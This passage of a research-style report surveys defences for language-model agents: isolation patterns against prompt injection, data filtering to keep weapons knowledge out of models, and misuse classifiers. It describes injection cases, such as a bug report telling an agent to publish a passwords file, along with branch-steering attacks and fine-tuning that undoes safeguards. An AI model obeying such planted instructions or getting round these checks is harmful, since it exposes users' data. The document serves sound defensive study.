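| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The choice of action, if the attacker controls the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | The content of those calls, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
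| Dual model | The privileged model handles untrusted values only by name | The values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | The values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Whatever the model extracted from the request before the deletion |

The right pattern depends on who might attack. A shop's chatbot faces hostile customers more often than hostile documents, so an action selector or context minimisation suits it better than a quarantined reader. For an assistant that sorts files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues favour giving each file to a separate model that can return only answers such as yes or no. A malicious file can then get itself misfiled, but it cannot make the assistant search for other files and copy them to a public drive.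 Restricting the assistant to a fixed list of commands could still permit that attack, even if each command looks innocent.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to have reliable security guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. Its patterns provide security by making agents somewhat less general.

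### Costs on harder tasks

Planning in advance is easiest when tools have clear names and predictable outputs, as they do in AgentDojo. It is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because such an agent normally looks at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a privileged model write a plan with branches for everything the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice or a page that failed to load. A separate vision model looked at the screen, and its answers determined which branch ran. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Around half of a plan consisted of alternatives that a given run never used.

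Foerster and colleagues report that the isolated agent keeps up to 57% of the performance of a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For that figure, a task counts as done if any of five attempts succeeded. The agent completed 28% of the same 109 tasks on its first attempt. A real user would need to know which attempt had worked, and could not safely attempt some tasks five times. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it sends the whole history back to the planner at every step.

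The plan keeps an attacker from adding actions, but Foerster and colleagues found that false information on the screen could still lead the agent down a harmful branch already in the plan, even with extra checks in place. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) likewise concludes that trusted planning alone doesn't prevent this. CaMeL's usual remedy, a policy for each tool, is hard to apply here. A policy can check the recipient of an e-mail before it is sent, but a click at a certain point on the screen might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is there.

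Companies increasingly use several agents together, with one handing out work to the others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that giving each agent its own CaMeL doesn't secure the group, because text that one agent treats as untrusted may reach another as part of its instructions. They fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and by having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On their version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. One of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without any of these defences, though they caution that stronger attacks might have worked on it.

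Their results also provide the best recent measure of how much isolation reduces task completion. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Most failures occurred because the plan was already fixed when a tool's result revealed the need for an extra step. In other cases, an agent could not find the requested data and returned figures for a similar machine or period, and the program continued as normal. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without any policies on what data may go where, so the figures reflect isolation alone and exclude the refusals that policies would probably add.

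A company that copies only one part of CaMeL may get little of its protection. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for planted instructions, tested a simplified defence based on CaMeL, with a fixed policy on commands but without the interpreter or the quarantined model. Attacks succeeded about as often as they did without the defence. Another system, Progent, which restricts an agent to the permissions its task needs, reduced task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. Both tests used adaptations, so the results are weak evidence against the full systems.

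### Products that use the idea

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. A stranger's report contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and publish it as a comment. Even if the model is fooled into reading the file, once it does, the software labels the conversation as private and blocks the model from posting to a public page. By default, the main model would see only a reference to the report, not the report itself.

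The protection depends on someone labelling the data. Microsoft's toolkit currently treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label creates a gap without any warning. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental support in GitHub's command-line assistant and in the server that connects agents to code on GitHub. That server labels material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. This rule is convenient, but it would label a hostile employee's text in a private repository as trusted.

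In Google's Chrome browser, the planning model reads web pages, so instructions planted in them can manipulate it. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the planner proposes. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), the critic receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so a page cannot manipulate it directly. A rejected action goes back to the planner, and after repeated failures the user can take over.

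The critic is one of the few checks deliberately designed not to see the hostile content. It doesn't need the web page because it only decides whether an action serves the user's goal. If somebody asked for a T-shirt and the planner proposes to open their bank account, the critic can reject the action without reading the page. It would have more trouble if an attacker got the planner to buy the wrong T-shirt. Google Cloud describes the critic as vetoing a hijacked agent's action "instantly". Parker more cautiously calls it an extra layer and gives no figure for how often it succeeds. Another component still reads the hostile text, because Chrome also runs a classifier over every page the agent sees. The agent is also designed to ask the user before payments and other sensitive steps.

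### Who decides what is allowed

All of these designs require someone to write the rules. To add a server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe each tool's output format, write a function that carries labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy for the tool. Debenedetti and colleagues list the work of specifying and maintaining policies among CaMeL's main limitations. Willison worries about what this would mean for ordinary users, and admits that even after two decades in application security he still doesn't fully understand the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

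A loose policy may permit the attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a critique of the system for business use, describes this weakness in sandboxes that control only which services a program can reach. If such a sandbox permits e-mail, a planted instruction can still get sensitive data out in a plausible message. CaMeL can check where the data in each message came from, but a policy that let every e-mail through would leave the same gap. The critique also argues that Python makes it hard to guarantee where information goes, and recommends a simpler language designed for security. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that other researchers found a related fault in CaMeL's interpreter, which can leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it.

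A strict policy interrupts the user more often. In the example of Bob's document, the user must judge whether an unfamiliar address is really Bob's, and somebody who has approved twenty such requests that day may not look closely. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing e-mail while jet-lagged. Information-flow control can reduce the interruptions, because it prompts the user only when labels conflict, and it can show which data would go to whom. The user still makes the decision, though, and may know less about the attack than the developers do.

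### Actions and judgements

Isolation works well for an agent that pays bills because its designers can define the dangerous actions in advance. They can require a known payee and set a limit on the amount, and neither rule requires interpreting the invoice. Isolation offers less protection when screening job applications, because a model has to read each CV to assess it. In the design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest, a separate model reads each CV and either scores it or fills in a form with fields such as years of experience, and ordinary software then ranks the candidates. This prevents a line planted in one CV from making the system reject everybody who worked for a certain company, but the line can still raise that CV's own score.

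Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this tolerable because an applicant could achieve the same by sending an especially good-looking CV. They argue similarly that a hostile product review can praise its own product but cannot affect how others are treated. The CV comparison is fair if somebody reads the leading CVs before deciding. They suggest linking each extracted fact to its source so that the user can check it. The comparison is less convincing if the score alone decides who gets an interview, because a candidate with two years of experience could then get credit for ten without claiming them anywhere a human reader would notice.

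A safety filter is in the same position as the CV scorer, but information-flow control can protect even less of its work. Everything the filter reads is untrusted and its only output is a verdict on that content, so information-flow control would label every verdict untrusted too. An operator who wants to act on the verdicts has to make an exception, such as the one FIDES can make for yes-or-no answers. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an instruction to a planner, but a wrong one can still let a dangerous message through.

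Quarantine still limits the damage. If a filter has no tools and reads each message separately, a malicious message can make it misjudge only that message. Microsoft recommends skipping FIDES when an agent has no privileged tools and the worst case is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". But for a filter, a wrong answer is the failure that matters, and keeping untrusted text away from the rest of the system doesn't make the filter's answers more accurate.

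## Filters that remove dangerous knowledge from training data

Developers can also search a model's training data for documents on a dangerous subject and remove them before training begins. If this works, the model lacks the knowledge to give a dangerous answer, so it matters less whether somebody finds a prompt that gets past its other safeguards.

Filtering training data is especially useful for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. People who run such a model themselves can leave out any separate filter. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on texts they choose. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo the safeguards developers add after training.

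To keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, a filter has to recognise it. Training collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so a program has to separate dangerous virology papers from ordinary medicine. Its developers need examples of both, so they and the filter must handle the dangerous material to keep it from the model.

### Building a filter from 24,453 papers

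O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford used a safer proxy for the real hazard, biology that is relevant to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The examples came from the makers of WMDP, a benchmark that tests models for such knowledge, who supply a "forget" corpus of 24,453 scientific papers to researchers who register for access, and 66,360 papers on general biology for contrast.

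The filter has two stages. The first is a word list, which the team made with Meta's language model Llama 3.3:

1. Llama read papers from the forget corpus and listed scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. The main text of *Deep Ignorance* gives the source as all 24,453 papers, while an appendix gives it as the 15,231 in the training portion.
2. In a second pass, Llama confirmed that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own.
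3. The team dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178.

A simple program escalates every document that contains at least two of these terms. In a test, it caught 98% of the documents on the forbidden subject, but only 44% of the documents it escalated were on that subject. The test set contained far more biology than the web does, so the 44% figure may not hold for real training data.

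The second stage is a small classifier, an encoder like Prompt Guard 2, that scores the escalated documents. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, of which only 74,272 came with labels from the benchmark's makers. Another 64,376 were papers that a smaller Llama model had rewritten as lecture transcripts, exams or articles, so that the classifier would recognise the subject outside scientific journals. Llama 3.3 labelled the remaining 59,536, which came from the web. Most of the training examples therefore depended on a language model that already contained enough knowledge of biology to write or judge them.

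### A million documents

Out of a million documents in the main stage of training, 915,800 pass on word lookup alone and 84,200 are candidates for removal. The strong filter removes all candidates. The weak filter also removes them all in the main stage, but in a shorter later stage with a higher proportion of scientific text, it sends candidates to the classifier. Of a million documents in that later stage, 93,600 go to the classifier, which removes 49,600 and returns 44,000 to the collection.

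The team also tried an "extra weak" filter, which uses the classifier in both stages and removes a document only if its score exceeds 0.5. The weak filter's threshold is 0.0105, so it removes documents with much lower scores.

| Filter | Removed per million documents, main stage | Removed per million documents, later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 84,200 | 93,600 |
| Weak | 84,200 | 49,600 |
| Extra weak | 9,400 | 20,200 |

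In the main stage, the classifier scored only about one in nine escalated documents above 0.5. The strong filter probably discards a lot of harmless biology, which the team accepted in order to miss as little dangerous material as possible. Even with the classifier in both stages, building and running the filter added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

### What the filtered models could still do

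O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the full collection of training data and some on filtered versions. They tested the models for dangerous knowledge in two ways. One test gave the model a question with four possible answers. The other gave it only the question, and software checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

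| Training data | Forbidden knowledge, options shown | Forbidden knowledge, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden. Their average score on four standard tests of general ability hardly changed with the strong filter and rose slightly with the weak one. But even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge of the subject, so the experiment cannot show how much knowledge a filter would remove from a much more capable model.

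The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the forget corpus. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened those added safeguards but left the filtered models as ignorant of the dangerous material as before.

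O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since an attacker who can run 100 can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable documents. O'Brien and colleagues expect the documents to be harder to obtain than the computing, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But the forget corpus served both to build the filter and to attack the filtered models, so controlling access to it is part of what protects the models. Its papers come from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so the restriction mainly protects the selection of papers.

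A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the forget corpus, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented this. None of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

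O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool may add little to the danger, because a person could use the same tool directly. This is a fair point about facts that are easy to find and understand, but it is less reassuring if the person could find a paper and would need the model to explain it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour.

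### Filtering parts of documents

When a harmless document contains a few sentences on a forbidden subject, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a neutral marker replaced them.

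Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured each filter's effect as a slowdown:

Slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

Replacing tokens left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. For removing whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from material it finds with a search tool.

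Rathi and Radford's results also suggest that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered from its training data. After the same refusal training, models trained on data with medical tokens replaced refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions noticeably more often. Models trained on data with whole medical documents removed did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that a model only has to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text to refuse correctly, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful.

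The token filter is small, with 224 million weights in each of its two halves, but its training labels came from far more capable models. Researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to decide which internal features of Google's Gemma 2 were medical, then used those features to find medical tokens. Even a small increase in the label error rate made filtering much less effective. Rathi and Radford note that as the model in training grows, it becomes harder to find a labelling model with such a large advantage over it. A company filtering data for its most capable model would probably have to rely on an earlier model that had learned the forbidden subject.

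### Models that read proteins

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn to fill in missing letters, and researchers can then use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Such models help with medicine and biotechnology, but they might also help somebody design a dangerous virus. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data for this reason.

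The filter can be much simpler here because a public database records which organism each protein comes from. The program can remove viral proteins by their labels, without judging what any of them does. Maiwald and colleagues compared filters ranging from one that removed only proteins of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data, to one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8%. In models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter had about 1.6 times the effect of the narrowest on performance with viral proteins, and neither did much harm to performance elsewhere.

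Removing viral proteins from the training data hurt predictions of viral mutations more in larger models. When the team scaled up from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered model's score on these predictions rose by 0.196 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the score of a model that had seen no viral proteins rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23. Most of the loss from filtering came from a single family, the retroviruses. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact figures are uncertain.

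Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability. The table shows how much computation this took for one of the hardest groups of viral proteins, in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations).

| Size of model | Computation to restore the lost ability |
|---|---|
| 150 million weights | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million weights | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs |
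| 3 billion weights | 14–24 exaFLOPs |

At a rental price of $4 an hour for one processor, the processor time in the last row costs between $47 and $79. This is trivial, but the cost rises with model size and might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. The attacker does not need a carefully assembled corpus, because most of the relevant sequences are public and can be found using the same public labels that developers use to remove viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data.

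### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous documents. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, lets the model train on those documents but tries to keep what it learns from them in one place. During ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient after each batch of text, which indicates how to adjust every weight so that the model predicts the text better. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments according to the text's label. In the version by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, it works as follows:

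1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject.
2. When the model reads text with the "dangerous" label, only the weights in the reserved part change.
3. When it reads text with the "safe" label, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. When it reads text with no label, the whole network takes part and any weight may change.
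5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The fourth step gives this method its advantage over filtering. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes the weights there, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a chosen place in the network, and related but unlabelled words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same place.

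Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part of the network, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. The rest of the network had therefore learned less than 1% of what it could have from the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens for the model to learn from.

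In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million weights that had trained on Wikipedia. They compared the result with two filters, one that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that removes particular knowledge from a finished model. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

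| Method | Biology tokens needed to regain the lost ability |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filter for biology | 85 million |
| Stricter filter | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 92 million |

Gradient routing was as hard to undo as the stricter filter, and the model kept more of its knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but training required about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. Shilov and colleagues expect the finished model to share the filtered models' weakness to dangerous information in the prompt.

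Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave one model removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering when every document was labelled, in models with up to 5 billion weights. With half the labels missing, removal worked much better, leaving the model able to predict the forbidden text only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a filtered model.

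The modules also let a company offer several versions of a model without training each one separately. The public could use a version without the virology module, while a vaccine laboratory could use the complete model. But the company still holds a working model with the dangerous knowledge, and somebody who stole the complete weights could get that knowledge by switching the module on, without any fine-tuning. A developer who publishes the weights can avoid passing on this risk by deleting the modules first.

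*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that have finished their main training. The method works on mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into components called experts and use only some of them for each token. It adds new experts, moves the hazardous knowledge into them and removes them before release. Some of the knowledge stays in the original weights, so the method then applies RMU lightly.

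Other methods use the dangerous documents to keep the model from learning what they contain. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the forget corpus as false biology and added the result to the training data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) had more success with a simpler approach. It used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and removed a fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it added one step on some of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting them.

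In a model with about a billion weights, this raised the amount of medical text needed to regain the lost ability about twentyfold, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens, with only a small loss of general ability. However, 2.09 million tokens is still only about as much text as 15 to 20 novels. The developer also cannot discard the dangerous documents after filtering, because the model has to process some of them throughout training.

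### Who still holds the dangerous material

The word list in *Deep Ignorance* would probably reveal little if it leaked. O'Brien and colleagues print 100 of its terms, and many, such as "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses", are routine in biology. Leaking a good classifier would be riskier, because somebody could use it to collect the documents it flags. The team published its filtering code but withheld the documents the filter removed. The main collection was a public set of web pages, so those documents are still available to anyone who can identify them.

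A language model turned the 15,231 papers in the training portion of the forget corpus into 45,801 additional documents for training the classifier, including lectures and exams that might be easier to follow than the originals. This was reasonable because the papers were a fairly harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. A developer who did the same with real weapons knowledge would have to protect the rewritten copies as carefully as the source, and would need a language model able to produce them.

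The people who chose and labelled the original papers also have the dangerous material, as does whoever decides which researchers are given the corpus. For commercial models, outsiders can rarely tell who these people are. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it or how they checked the result.

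After release, the model may regain access to the subject if somebody connects it to a search tool or a document collection. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company running its own model could use such a connection deliberately, keeping dual-use material in a separate database that only trusted users can open. The model's weights would then contain less dangerous knowledge, but the company would have to guard the database and decide whom to trust.

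## Misuse classifiers built from secret or synthetic examples

A developer who cannot rule out that a model has dangerous knowledge also needs to check the conversations people have with it. Some of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous conversation about nuclear weapons is secret. Government specialists are not allowed to share it with a private company, and the company must protect the privacy of its users' conversations. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear stockpile, built a filter together under both restrictions.

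### Testing in a top secret environment

The NNSA began by red-teaming the models themselves, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to find out whether somebody could use them to help develop a weapon. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a top secret environment.

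Outside testers usually connect to a system that the developer runs. In this pilot, the model ran inside the testers' secure environment. They could ask questions based on classified knowledge and judge the answers against it, without the questions or answers leaving that environment, but outsiders learn very little from such tests. Anthropic disclosed no findings from the pilot, although it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. The public therefore doesn't know whether Claude gave the testers anything useful, which makes it hard to judge how much the company needed a filter.

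When results of classified tests come out, they may be incomplete or contradictory. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) describes tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies on a later model. A senator told a public hearing that the model "broke into" almost all of the classified systems within hours. An anonymous official said that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Outsiders have no way to check which account is right.

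In August 2026 the US government settled the details of voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking abilities. A White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

### A list that the company could read

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators. These are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development instead of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team. Anthropic describes the rest of the work as follows:

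1. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign.
2. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic test prompts of both kinds.
3. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA.
4. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the labels that the prompts should have received.
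5. Anthropic revised the classifier in response to the agency's comments, and the two repeated the cycle.
6. Anthropic put the classifier to work on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that, to protect privacy, Anthropic generated the prompts instead of using real conversations.

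The NNSA could check the filter without seeing any user's conversation, and Anthropic could build it without access to the secrets behind the list. Every correction to a label still gave the company a little information, because it showed roughly where the experts separate harmful content from harmless content, but the agency could decide each time whether to disclose it.

An expert can correct the label on a prompt that Anthropic has written, but cannot supply a missing prompt if its subject is classified. Such subjects have to stay out of both the list and the test. If a user asked about one of them, the classifier could catch the question only if it resembled something on the list.

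### What the test figures imply

Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. The remaining 5.2% of harmful prompts were labelled benign. In *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, Axios originally described the 5.2% as benign conversations labelled harmful, but later corrected the error.

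Anthropic did not publish how many of the prompts were harmful, but its figures are enough for an estimate. If there were no false alarms, every error was a miss. Misses made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of harmful ones, so:

Share of prompts that were harmful = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

In a test of exactly 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 benign. A classifier with a true false positive rate of 3.7% would have about a one in 20 chance of producing no false positives on 81 benign prompts. The result is therefore compatible with any true rate from zero to roughly 3.7%.

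That range matters because harmful conversations are much rarer in real traffic than in the test. If people had 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 concerning ones, the classifier would catch about 95 of the concerning ones. At a false positive rate of 3.7%, it would also flag 3,700 harmless ones, so about one flag in 40 would be correct. At 0.1%, it would flag 100 harmless ones, and about half of the flags would be correct. Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false positives to show with reasonable confidence that the rate was below 0.1%.

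Anthropic takes the zero false positives as a sign that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but about 81 prompts are too few to support that. Repeated testing and revision may also have inflated the figures, unless the final test used new prompts. Anthropic doesn't specify in its announcement whether it did.

### False alarms about the news

In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news, after events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second step, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With the additional context, the system correctly identified them as discussions of current events.

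Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic data captures poorly. Its test prompts were clear examples of harmful or benign exchanges. Prompt writers also can't anticipate the news, so a classifier may perform well for months and then produce many false alarms when a subject suddenly becomes popular. The second step helps, but it requires the system to process more of what users write.

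The evidence on detection in real use is thinner. For example, Anthropic reports that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts sent during routine testing by its own red-teamers, who did not know about the new classifier. This was a fair blind test, but prompts written to sound concerning are probably more like the synthetic examples than like questions from someone trying to avoid attention. Anthropic gives no detection rate or false positive rate for real traffic. It could estimate the false positive rate by reviewing flagged conversations, but the detection rate also depends on harmful conversations that nobody noticed.

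### Whether the model had secrets to give away

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks the exercise is "security theater". The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarises her argument that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

Her argument is persuasive if the danger lies in particular secret facts, but weaker if a model could help by finding, explaining and combining public ones, which is much of what people use chatbots for. The classifier could also alert Anthropic to a user with dangerous intentions even if Claude's answers were useless. The NNSA's red-teaming presumably produced evidence on how much Claude could help, but outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the findings.

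### Rules and generated examples

Sharma and colleagues based the training examples for Anthropic's earlier filter against chemical weapons on written rules. Those rules refer to the public lists of controlled chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Because no secret list was needed, the team could publish the rules in full, so anyone can see which subjects the filter is meant to cover.

Sharma and colleagues think the filter would refuse too much without the rules on permitted subjects, such as the chemistry of cooking, batteries and water purification. They also added harmless text to the training data, which they got from outside contractors and not from customers' conversations. They later ran the finished filter on 5,000 real conversations to measure how many it would refuse.

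The classifier on replies has to reach a verdict before the reply is complete. During training it sees replies with a label for the whole text, harmful or harmless, and predicts that label after every token. Training adjusts its weights to reduce this total:

*L* = *λ* × *L*(next token) + the sum of *L*(label, *t*) for *t* = 1 to *T*

*T* is the number of tokens in the reply, and *L*(label, *t*) measures how wrong the prediction was after the first *t* tokens. The first term, weighted by *λ*, measures how well the classifier still predicts the next token, which helps keep it from overfitting the labelled examples. The classifier is penalised whenever it reaches the correct label late, so it learns to predict from the opening of a reply what the rest will contain.

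Sharma and colleagues checked whether the reply classifier stops replies early enough. Of 10,000 attacks, the two classifiers together blocked 96.7% and let 3.3% through. In 117 of the blocked attacks, or 1.17% of all attempts, the reply classifier stepped in only after the user had been shown text that a language model judged harmful. Dangerous text may therefore have reached the attacker in up to about 4.5% of attempts.

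### Refusals and computing costs

The published results come from three versions of the filter, which differ greatly in how much ordinary traffic they refuse.

| Version | Subjects | Effect on ordinary traffic | Evidence against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% refused | More than 3,000 hours of red-teaming |
| Improved version | The same | About 1.74% refused | Replayed prompts from that red-teaming |
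| Improved version for chemistry | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points more refused than without the filter | Automated attacks, about 95% stopped |

The prototype filter, which human red-teamers attacked, would have been unusable in a commercial chatbot. The improved version did better on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, but they had written those prompts to defeat the prototype and might have found others that defeated the improved version. In the chemistry test, the increase of 0.38 percentage points meant 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations. The increase was larger for people who asked about chemistry.

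The chemistry filter added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot, based on Anthropic's prices and the average length of 1,000 conversations. The team had reduced the cost by building the classifiers from a smaller model than the chatbot's. Anthropic's 2026 successor to the filter reduces it further by reading the chatbot's activations first.

Sharma and colleagues also estimate what the filter might achieve against somebody attempting a long technical project. They assume that every step has to succeed and that an unrestricted model gives the attacker a 95% chance at each. With the filter, they assume a 60% chance of an equally good answer and a 40% chance of one with half the detail, which lowers the chance of success at that step to 50%. The average chance per step is then:

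0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the project falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰). Sharma and colleagues put the reduction at roughly five orders of magnitude, but they call the model illustrative and acknowledge that real attackers can recover from some errors. If the attacker could repeat each failed step once with the same chance of success, the chance of completing the project would fall from 88% to 7%, a thirteenfold reduction. The filter would still be useful, but the much larger reduction depends on the assumption that one failed step ends the project.

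### Where the dangerous examples go

With generated examples, people don't have to write dangerous instructions or collect them from real incidents. A company can also cover a new subject by changing the rules and generating another set. But this shifts the risk to the helpful-only model that writes the examples, which can answer further questions of the same kind. Someone who stole that model could learn more than someone who stole the training examples, because they could ask it for answers the examples don't include.

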